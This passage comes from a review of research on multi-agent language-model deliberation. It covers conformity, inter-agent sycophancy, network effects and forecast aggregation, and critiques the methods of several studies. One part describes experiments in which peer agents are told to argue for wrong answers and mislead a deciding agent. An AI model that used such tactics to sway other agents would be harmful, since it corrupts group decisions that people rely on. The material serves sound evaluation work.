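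The 18.5% figure is less reliable than it looks because each call ran only once, and GPT-4o's answers vary even at its least random setting. On GPQA, identical first calls disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons. An agent may therefore keep its answer in one call and change it in the next by chance. Because the copies disagree on these questions, the new answer will often match a peer's, and the method will then count the agent as a conformist.

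The overall rates of change allow a rough check. Agents changed 37.0% of answers alone and 46.8% after seeing their peers' answers, so the peers' answers added about ten points, not 18.5. The two figures differ mainly because 581 agents changed their answer alone but kept it after seeing their peers' answers, either by chance or because those answers supported theirs. A second call without peers would show how many of the 960 "conformists" were merely unstable. Until that is done, 10% to 18% seems a fair estimate for this model, though this range leaves out agents that were unstable alone and also followed their peers.

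The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA, with no peers involved, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Prompts that ask an outlier agent to revise its answer usually ask it to reconsider, so that word may account for some of the changes.

Other models behave very differently. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when working alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them made its own more stable. Among answers that were stable when the model worked alone, the share that then switched to a peer's answer was 29% for GPT-4o, about 22% for DeepSeek and about 39% for Qwen. The share of convergence that is conformity therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

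This movement gave the group no advantage over self-revision, in which each model made a second attempt privately. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% of the time both after self-revision and after reading the peers' reasons. On 214 questions, only one of these two later votes was right, and each was right on 107 of them. Reading the reasons used 57% more tokens than self-revision. *The Cost of Consensus*, which used different models, also found no general advantage over self-revision.

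Hao and colleagues added a prompt encouraging independence in the fifth of cases where the agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. In those cases, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

### The lone dissenter

The agent that no peer agrees with matters more for outlier revision than the average agent does. Hao and colleagues break down their results by how many of an agent's four peers shared its first answer. The table covers agents whose answers were stable when they worked alone, and every wrong agent in it had at least one peer with the right answer.

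| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer (answers only / with reasons) | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer (answers only / with reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% / 95.9% | 60.1% / 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% / 61.3% | 47.9% / 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% / 24.9% | 34.0% / 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% / 6.5% | 18.9% / 14.8% |

When they had equal support, wrong agents generally switched to the right answer more often than right agents switched to a wrong one, by an average of between eight and nine points. The order reverses in the top row, where 94 of the 98 right agents that stood alone gave up their answer after reading their peers' reasons.

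Part of this reversal comes from how answer changes are counted. When a lone agent is right, switching to any peer's answer makes it wrong, whereas a wrong agent counts as corrected only if it switches to the right answer. Still, the result is a problem for a procedure that singles out dissenters. Reading peers' reasons is supposed to keep an agent from switching just because it is outnumbered, but when a lone agent is right, every reason it reads supports a wrong answer.

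In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had answered wrongly and set the answers of each one's four peers by hand. When no peer was right, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. When one peer was right and the other three gave the same wrong answer, this rose only to 14.0%. It rose to 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three. Most of these agents ended up right only when the right answer had at least as much support among their peers as the wrong one.

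### Numbers, expertise and style

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied the pressure on an agent that makes the final decision after reading responses from five peers. Some peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong option. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions in science, mathematics and engineering, with all six agents running on the same model.

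| Peers arguing for the wrong option | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |

Accuracy fell little with one or two misleading peers, and the larger falls began once they formed a majority. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, was also misled. On questions about gender identity whose right answer was "unknown", its accuracy fell from 97.5% with no misleading peers to 48.1% with four and 21.5% with five.

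These falls partly reflect the deciding agent's instructions, so they don't measure conformity alone. Its prompt was to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and its standing instructions were to combine their views into one conclusion. An agent that went with four peers out of five was roughly following those instructions. It also did not see an earlier answer of its own that it could defend.

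Ko and colleagues varied the expertise of the misleading peers by changing the model they ran on. When three peers misled a Qwen2.5-7B agent, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 29.9% if the peers also ran on Qwen2.5-7B and 22.6% if they ran on Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o misled both Qwen models less effectively than Qwen2.5-14B did, and Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily swayed by others of their own family. The deciding agent was never told which model wrote each response, so it could judge expertise only from the text. Being swayed by a better-written argument is persuasion, so this experiment is weak evidence that agents defer to status.

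Longer messages had a similar effect. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by three to four points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Qwen2.5-14B lost about ten points on the BBQ questions whose text states the answer but almost none on those where the answer is "unknown". Appeals to credibility or logic lowered the larger model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Rhetoric had little effect on the smaller model and occasionally made it more accurate.

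A long argument contains more points as well as more words, so these results don't show whether agents respond to content or to appearance. Hao and colleagues came closer to separating the two by keeping the question and the wrong answer fixed and changing how one peer presented that answer. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
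|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The levels in the table are not typical of debate, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had already proved easy to sway. In about half of the cases, they also assigned the agent a correct "previous answer" that it had not given. The comparison down each column is more useful. GPT-4o followed the peer more often when it sent text that only looked like reasoning, while DeepSeek did so less often. All three models followed the peer most often when it gave a specific but false argument. Hiding how many agents support an answer, a remedy aimed at conformity, would not prevent that.

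### Turning sycophancy up and down

If sycophancy causes agents to agree too readily, making them more sycophantic should make debates worse. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested this. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. For a debater, that means abandoning a right answer to match a peer's wrong one. For a judge, it means echoing a polished or confident response without assessing it. The definition includes a motive that a transcript can't show directly, so they rely on three measures:

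- The disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right and do not end with everyone right.
- The negative agreement rate is meant to capture how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is another model's rating of how far an agent echoes others without reasoning of its own.

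Stubbornness raises the collapse rate as much as sycophancy does. If one agent is right, the other is wrong, and both keep their answers for five rounds, the debate counts as a collapse even though neither agent changed its answer.

Across the settings on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate correlated at 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents who abandon right answers mostly do so through superficial agreement. But they instructed the model that rated sycophancy to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that drops its answer for a peer's will tend to score high on both measures, so some of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined.

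The controlled experiment by Yao and colleagues is better evidence. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy, and tested every combination in pairs of debaters.

| Pair on CommonsenseQA | No added persona | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B agents | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
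| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

Two peacemakers gave the worst result for the Qwen pair. Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points. More sycophancy therefore does harm, as expected, but removing it helped little. The best Qwen combination beat the pair without personas by a quarter of a point, which could be luck, since it was the best of 45. The best result for the mixed pair on CommonsenseQA came from two troublemakers, although Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers with peacemakers.

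Making a judge more or less sycophantic hardly changed accuracy, which stayed around 86% to 87% on CommonsenseQA. One plausible reason is that the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, and when they disagreed, sycophancy gave it no reason to favor one debater over another.

### Who hears whom

In most of these experiments, every agent hears from all the others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, connected seven agents in different ways and asked them whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. In a ring, each agent heard from two to five neighbours, and in a complete network, each heard from all six others. In a star, six agents reported to a central agent that made the decision.

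In most runs a formula, not the model, set each agent's updated answer. Let y be 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", p an agent's stated confidence, and α the weight on its own view. The agent's score is

sᵢ = (α·pᵢ·yᵢ + (1 − α)·Σ pⱼ·yⱼ) / (α·pᵢ + (1 − α)·Σ pⱼ),

where the sums cover its neighbours, and its new answer is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. Take an agent that answers "true" with confidence 0.9 and an α of 0.75, which Han and colleagues call self-reliant. If two neighbours answer "false" with confidence 0.8, its score is 0.37 and it keeps its answer. If six do, the score is 0.64 and the formula overrules it. Denser networks are bound to produce more conformity under this rule, because the neighbours' sum grows with their number.

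The parameter α also does not measure how much the agents actually influence one another. At an α of 1, the formula gives the neighbours no weight, yet fully connected GPT-4o agents reached unanimity in 2.9 rounds on average, compared with 5.8 at an α of 0. The agents still read their neighbours' reports before answering, so the text probably influenced them.

The runs without the formula are more informative. GPT-4o agents with two neighbours took 6.9 rounds to agree and were right on 71% of the claims, while those with six neighbours took 5.0 rounds and were right on 76%. The denser network agreed faster with no measured loss of accuracy, but the five-point gain is uncertain because the reported standard errors are as large as nine points. In the runs with the formula, Han and colleagues also found that denser networks and lower self-reliance produced more wrong verdicts held with high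 confidence.

In the star network, the hub agreed more often with agents running the same model. A GPT-4o hub's verdict matched 87% of the GPT-4o agents' answers and 74% of the GPT-3.5 agents'. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards familiar reasoning, but copies of one model tend to give the same answers even without contact. Comparing these results with those of a hub that decided before reading the reports would show how much of the difference comes from influence.

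### Domination

A panel can also converge because everyone follows one agent, and Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose a measure of this. Whenever an agent adopts another's previous answer, the other agent earns credit, weighted by a model's rating of the adopter's reasoning. If agent a holds the share pₐ of all the credit among A agents, then

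asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ pₐ·log pₐ) / log A.

Asymmetry is 0 when all agents are equally influential and 1 when one agent has all the influence. Three agents with credits of 4, 1 and 1 have an asymmetry of 0.21. When Pitre and colleagues instructed one agent to dominate, asymmetry changed more than their other three measures of the debate process, which cover engagement, responsiveness and balance.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, low asymmetry correlated with correct answers much more strongly (rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the model) than consensus did (0.17 to 0.20). When the initial majority was wrong, debates that scored well on the process measures recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates that scored badly.

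The second comparison is partly circular, because the engagement score counts justified changes of answer, and a panel can't recover from a wrong majority unless at least one agent changes its answer. Responsiveness counts moves towards answers with more support, which conforming agents also make, so only a model's rating of the reasoning separates good responsiveness from conformity here. The agents also had complementary roles, such as sceptic and evidence reader, which makes shared influence desirable. In a panel where one agent already has the right answer, high asymmetry in influence might be the best outcome.

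### Agreement where there is nothing to be right about

Conformity is easiest to see when agents can't persuade or correct one another. Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues created these conditions in a 2026 *Science Advances* study. According to ScienceAlert, each agent began with one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group agreed.

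De Marzo and colleagues call the strength of this tendency the "majority force". It is the one number that differs between models in a law that also describes magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another. In the simplest model of a magnet, the Curie–Weiss model, the chance of choosing option A is

P(A) = ½ · (1 + tanh(β·m)),

where m is the share of the group holding A minus the share holding B, and β is the majority force. Suppose 60% hold A, so m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, an agent picks A 55% of the time, less than A's current share, so the lead shrinks. With β at 2 it picks A 69% of the time, and the lead grows. The dividing line is a β of 1.

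Above a certain size, groups became very unlikely to agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the limits for late-2026 models are unknown. Group size can also change or even reverse a preference that the agents share, according to a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A result from a panel of five may therefore not hold for a panel of fifty.

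Experiments like these show that agents will follow a majority without seeing any argument, and they can measure how strongly. They can't show whether following it makes answers better or worse. On a factual question, an agent also has its own evidence, and its answer depends on whether that evidence or the majority force is stronger. Suppose the two add together, and an agent that would be right 90% of the time alone faces a unanimous wrong group. With a majority force of 0.5, it would still be right 77% of the time, but with a force of 2, only 14%. If the group were right, the same force would push the agent equally hard toward the right answer. A panel with a strong majority force can therefore still be very accurate, as long as its majorities are usually right.

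### An experiment for outlier revision

An experimenter can adapt the method of Hao and colleagues to a panel that gives numbers. The experimenter collects independent estimates on questions with known answers and has the program flag an outlier, then sends the same revision request from the same starting point in separate calls, changing only the feedback. In the running example, the outlier's answer is 88, the mean of the other four is 43, and the true answer is 40.

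1. The outlier revises alone, with no information about the group.
2. The outlier sees the true mean of the others, 43.
3. The outlier sees a false mean, 133, which is equally far away on the other side.
4. As a control, a randomly chosen agent that is not an outlier goes through the same three calls. Its false mean is also 45 away from its own answer.

The request must use the same wording throughout and give no reasons, since reasons would reintroduce persuasion. Each call should be run several times, because a single run is weak evidence about an agent whose answers vary between runs. The table shows what the outlier would answer under four pure patterns.

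| Pattern | Alone | Shown 43 | Shown 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds its mistake on a second look | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Disagreement makes it check, and it finds its mistake | 88 | 40 | 40 |
| It conforms, moving 80% of the way to the group | 88 | 52 | 124 |
| It keeps its answer | 88 | 88 | 88 |

Showing agents a false group mean can distinguish correction from conformity, because an agent that is correcting its errors ends near the truth whichever mean it sees, while one that is conforming follows the mean. Without the false mean, answers of 40 and 52 would both look like sensible responses to the group.

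Real averages will mix the patterns, but the two means are equally far from the outlier's first answer of 88, which helps to separate the patterns. Suppose outliers like this one average 80 after revising alone, 50 after seeing the true mean of 43 and 100 after seeing the false mean of 133. The two groups that saw a mean moved by −38 and +12, an average of −13. This average is the part of the movement that doesn't depend on which mean the agents saw, and 8 of the 13 points also appear when they revise alone. Dividing the 50-point gap between the two groups by the 90-point gap between the means gives a pull of 0.56, so these outliers moved a little over half of the way towards the mean they saw, on top of any correction. The calculation assumes that both means pull equally hard. If 133 pulls much less than 43, the agents are judging the figure's plausibility, which counts in their favour.

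The call without feedback controls for regression to the mean. Outliers are the panel's most extreme answers, so a fresh attempt will tend to land nearer the group's answers even if the agent hasn't seen them. The fair starting point for measuring the group's influence is therefore the average of 80, not the original 88.

The random agent shows whether revision is related to error. Suppose it answers 42, which is close to the truth, and is told a false mean of 87. If it moves as far towards 87 as the outlier moved towards 43, the procedure shifts any agent that is told it is far from the group, whether or not its answer is wrong.

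Questions on which an outlier is closer to the truth than the group best distinguish error correction from conformity. If revision corrects errors, these outliers should mostly keep their answers after seeing the group's actual mean, while mistaken outliers should move. If both move equally far, the group's position is driving the revision, and the procedure will improve answers only as often as the group is right.

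## Does deliberation improve forecasts and risk estimates?

Forecasts suit outlier revision because a program can measure how far apart two probabilities are. Researchers can also score forecasts directly once the outcome is known. They often have to test risk estimates indirectly, because nobody observes the true probability of, say, a successful attack on a hospital.

### Scoring a probability

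The Brier score and log loss both measure forecast error, so lower values are better. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, (p − y)². Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

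Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance that US jobless claims will exceed 220,000 in a given week. The table compares that forecast with a 50% forecast and with one of near certainty.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

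With both the Brier score and log loss, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this property strict propriety. For example, an agent that believes 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16 if it reports 80% and a worse score of 0.20 if it reports 100%. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, so one bad forecast can move the average of a whole test.

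Because the Brier score is a squared error, the error identity applies to it. But the true value is always 0% or 100%, so forecasts can't err in opposite directions and cancel out. A lone outlier is therefore either the panel's best forecast or its worst. Suppose three agents say 70%, 75% and 10%, and the third revises to the group mean of 52%. The median stays at 70%, but the mean rises to 66%. The mean's Brier score improves from 0.23 to 0.12 if the event happens and worsens from 0.27 to 0.43 if it doesn't.

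### Three models and 202 questions

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether agents' forecasts improve after they read one another's. Three agents each answered 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. They first answered each question alone, then read the other two agents' forecasts and reasons and answered again. The researchers instructed them not to feel obliged to change their answers. The group's forecast in each round was the median of the three agents' forecasts.

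Diverse groups had one agent each from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while other groups had three copies of one of these models. For each question, Schneider and Schramm also had a model condense the commentary on Metaculus into three separate pieces of background information. Every agent received all three pieces when information was shared, and a different piece when it was divided. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard deviations.

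| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change (95% interval) | p-value | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 (−0.055 to +0.011) | 0.18 | −0.008 |
| Diverse, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 (−0.036 to −0.004) | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Same model, divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 (−0.035 to +0.051) | 0.72 | +0.001 |
| Same model, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 (−0.007 to +0.047) | 0.14 | +0.007 |

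Only diverse groups with shared information improved significantly, by about 4%, and that result is fragile. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for multiple comparisons, and a strict adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. A single wrong forecast made with 99% confidence would also add 0.023 to the average log loss over 202 questions, which is more than the effect itself. But the Brier scores, which are less sensitive to such errors, show the same pattern.

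The contrast between diverse and same-model groups is a little stronger than either result alone. With shared information, their changes differ by 0.040, about 2.5 standard errors assuming the two results are independent. The contrast also partly makes up for the lack of a self-revision baseline, because the same-model groups considered each question a second time too and didn't improve.

Nearly all of the harm in the same-model groups came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions, while log loss hardly changed for groups of GPT-5 or Claude agents. Each model answered only about 67 questions per condition, so one or two confident mistakes could account for Gemini's rise.

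A Brier gain of 0.009 from deliberation would be useful if it is real. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports a forecaster that beats the best single frontier agent by 0.011. The paper's benchmark of 1,417 questions can detect differences of 0.004, so a test of deliberation on that scale could determine whether the 0.009 gain is real.

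### Giving each agent different evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, argue that agents that read the same documents make the same mistakes and have little to tell one another. In their model, each agent's error is a mixture of a part due to public evidence, with weight ρ, and a part due to its own private evidence, with weight 1 − ρ. If the parts are independent and have variances P for the public part and V for the private part, the correlation between two agents' errors is

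ρ²·P / (ρ²·P + (1 − ρ)²·V).

With P equal to V, the correlation is 1 when all the evidence is public and 0.5 when half of it is. It reaches 1 because the model leaves out random variation between copies. The model also assumes that private documents are independent, which is rarely true of documents about one event. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

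Their system, InfoDelphi, ranks up to 30 documents per question by how well they match its wording. All three agents get the top half, and the program gives out the rest one at a time, to each agent in turn. Each agent makes a forecast, reads the others' forecasts and reasons, and forecasts again. The program then averages the final log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), weighting each by its absolute value, so forecasts further from 50% have more influence. For forecasts of 90%, 60% and 40%, this rule gives 83%, compared with a plain mean of 63%. Outlier revision instead reduces the influence of agents far from the group.

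Li and colleagues tested InfoDelphi with GPT-5.4-mini on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. InfoDelphi had a Brier score of 0.178, and its forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 77.9% of the questions. The Brier score and percentage were 0.216 and 69.9% for a single agent that read all the documents and reasoned step by step, and 0.202 and 73.9% for ordinary debate among three agents with all the documents. The table shows the results of changing one part of InfoDelphi at a time.

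| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Private documents dealt at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Equal weights in the final average | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| A third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| No discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Discussion without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

Giving every agent all the documents removed about half of InfoDelphi's gain over no discussion. But InfoDelphi's score of 0.178 seems to come from a lucky run, since the same system with the same model averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The versions with shared documents, random dealing, equal weights or a third round are all within ordinary variation of that average, while the two versions without an exchange of reasons fall outside it. InfoDelphi is therefore better evidence for letting agents read one another's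 reasons than for giving them different documents.

The benefit of discussion also depended on the model. Over three runs, the Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.163 with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only from 0.209 to 0.204 with Llama-4-Scout. None of these tests had models revise their forecasts without discussion, so some of the gain may come from making a second attempt.

Another agent's forecast can add information even without reasons, because it reflects evidence that the first agent hasn't seen. Li and colleagues explain the poor result without reasons by arguing that numbers alone can't add information about the outcome, which would hold if an agent's next forecast depended only on its own last one. Suppose two agents start at even odds, and independent evidence moves one to 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and the other to 70% (7 to 3). Multiplying the odds gives 28 to 3, or about 90%, without either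 agent sharing a document. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that this pooling needs exact probabilities from every agent and a more complex rule when their evidence overlaps. InfoDelphi's agents share half of their documents, so multiplying their odds would count the shared evidence several times.

Some individual cases show how agents' reasons affected one another's forecasts. In one, three agents estimated the probability that buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency Monad. Two gave estimates of 97% and 93% because they had read about record demand. The third had the sale's official page, which showed $276 million, and gave an estimate of 1%. After reading its reasons, the other two also lowered their estimates to 1%.

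Outlier revision would have worked badly here. The mean was 64%, so a program with a 40-point threshold would have flagged only the agent that was right, and the basic loop would never have shown the official figure to the other two.

Another case casts doubt on the benchmark. Li and colleagues admitted only documents from before a question's resolution date, but one agent cited a Polymarket page showing that the market had already resolved to "No". Its reasons, which included this leaked answer, helped move another agent's forecast from 86% to 11%. Discussion can therefore improve the score by spreading leaked answers as well as insights.

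### Does divided evidence help?

In Schneider and Schramm's diverse groups, discussion lowered log loss by about the same amount whether the information was divided or shared. Their same-model groups with divided information are the closest match to InfoDelphi, which also runs on one model. In those groups, the Brier score changed by +0.001 (95% interval roughly −0.016 to +0.018). InfoDelphi's average gain from discussion, 0.019, is just outside that range, so the studies seem to conflict.

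The most likely cause is the evidence itself. Schneider and Schramm found that their background information didn't detectably improve even the independent forecasts, so agents couldn't gain much by pooling it. On the Polymarket questions, a few documents were decisive, such as the official sale page, and a single reader could miss them among 20 or 30 others. Most of the documents may not have been useful, since GPT-5.4-mini scored better without any documents (0.201) than when it read them all and reasoned step by step (0.216).

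How the forecasts are combined also matters. If one of three agents has the decisive fact but persuades neither of the others, taking the median discards its forecast, while InfoDelphi's weighting moves the result towards a confident agent's forecast. This weighting helps when confidence comes from good evidence, though it would do harm if one agent had a persuasive but misleading document.

Giving agents different documents doesn't by itself stop their forecasts from converging. Discussion removed 90% to 92% of the variance between forecasts, both when all the documents were shared and when the private ones were dealt at random. It removed 73% when the private documents were dealt by relevance. Dividing the evidence also doesn't help if every agent's documents support the same error. When asked whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three agents had reports of strikes in June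 and said 98%, so a program looking for outliers would have found none. Their forecasts rose to at least 99.5% after discussion, but the market resolved to "No", probably because its criteria excluded the June strikes.

### What later rounds add to a risk estimate

Scalable Delphi, the system with expert personas and an anonymous summary from a mediator, estimates quantities whose true values are usually unknown. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested it first on similar quantities with known values. A panel of five personas, all running on either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, estimated how often AI systems succeed at the tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks. For each estimate, the panel saw the other published success rates and descriptions of the systems, but not the rate it was estimating.

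The estimates correlated with the real rates at 0.87 to 0.95. With each benchmark task counted as a yes-or-no event, the panels' Brier score was about 0.129 (lower is better), compared with 0.163 for always stating the overall success rate. Telling strong systems from weak ones improved the panels' score by 0.040, while slight mismatches between their probabilities and the observed rates worsened it by 0.006.

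None of this accuracy came from deliberation, because each persona answered once and Lorenz and Fritz averaged the answers. For one benchmark, the 600 model calls they report are exactly enough for five personas to answer once on each of 30 success rates under four versions of the evidence, which leaves none for a mediator or a second round. Accuracy did depend heavily on the evidence. On the benchmark Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the panels saw only anonymous numbers and above 0.85 when they had the full descriptions.

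The comparisons with human experts used the full procedure, with a mediator and a second round. Two human panels had estimated how much AI tools of increasing ability would raise the chance of a successful cyberattack, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was only 5.0 points from the first human panel, so it was at least 11.6 points from the second. Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the first. Because the two human panels disagreed this much, agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

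In a second study, on ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz measured what the mediator's summary changed. The table gives the average difference between estimates.

| Comparison | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Mediation removed about four-fifths of the disagreement within a panel but almost none of the disagreement between models. This was nearly inevitable, because each panel ran on one model and received no output from the other. A panel's final spread of half a point greatly understates the uncertainty in its estimate, since changing the model would move the estimate by several points.

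For some quantities, panels run on different models gave very different estimates. When asked how many ransomware groups would be active if criminals had the most capable AI, Opus 4.1's panel averaged 176 in the first round and GPT-5.1's averaged 27. After mediation, their medians were 175 and 27, and the human experts' median was 30. The second round did not correct the difference between the models in this example. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that estimates vary more with the base model than with the persona.

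Mediation could also make an estimate worse. One question concerned the average ransom that victims pay, but its wording left unclear whether to count victims who pay nothing. The briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question as Lorenz and Fritz had intended and answered $575,000.

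The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." If the other four kept their figures, the panel's mean fell to $194,000, further from the intended reading.

This is only one case, but the persona did almost exactly what outlier revision requires, and it gave its distance from the group as the reason. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer and suggested that its colleagues were mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Clarifying the question solved the problem. When Lorenz and Fritz stated that the figure applied only to victims who pay, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

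### How far a median gets without discussion

*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) studied aggregation without communication. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and product prices from photographs, with 100 images per task. The median of the three models' estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses on average, and it was consistently more accurate than the mean.

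The 68% figure somewhat overstates how well the median performed. The median of three guesses can never be the farthest from the truth, so at most one of the three can be closer. On the price task, where each model guessed once, the median was therefore bound to beat the 50% baseline that Talebirad and colleagues used.

Talebirad and colleagues' comparison of two sources of diversity is more useful. Most of the gain came from combining different models, while asking one model repeatedly at different temperatures cost more and improved accuracy only marginally. Some single models beat the median estimate on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. Better information could help more than either source of diversity. Adding the product's title cut the median estimate's average error on prices from 88% to 45% of the true price. The study tested only visual tasks, using the versions of the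 three models available in June 2025, so the effects may differ in size for forecasts.

Schneider and Schramm's results allow the same comparison for forecasts, with discussion as an added step. Their regression gives the average log loss of a single agent before discussion, which shows how much of the improvement came from taking the median alone.

| Group and information | Average agent | Median, no discussion | Median after discussion |
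|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, divided | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Diverse, shared | 0.529 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Same model, divided | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Same model, shared | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Taking the median helped in all four conditions, and it helped more than discussion did, even in the diverse groups. It also helped more when the information was divided among the agents, although each agent then knew less. Li and colleagues' model predicts this, since agents with different information should make less similar errors. If the pattern is real, part of the benefit of dividing information does not require agents to read each other's forecasts. The differences are small compared with the variation between questions, so the pattern needs a larger test.

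An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues compared revision with averaging more directly. According to Talebirad and colleagues, language models' forecasts improved when the models could revise them after seeing a human crowd's median forecast, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still. The study also found that the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people, although it used only 31 questions.

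Some strong forecasting systems now rely on this kind of aggregation. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on ForecastBench with a system that runs several independent trials and combines their probabilities. In each trial, the model revises its beliefs as it finds new evidence, without access to the other trials' forecasts.

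## Does deliberation bring grades and ratings closer to expert judgement?

Essays have no answer key, so researchers test automated grading by comparing its marks with those of human graders, who often disagree with each other. In two studies, adding discussion or debate between models brought the marks somewhat closer to the human ones, but much of the improvement came from better rubrics and examples of marked essays.

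### Reliability and validity

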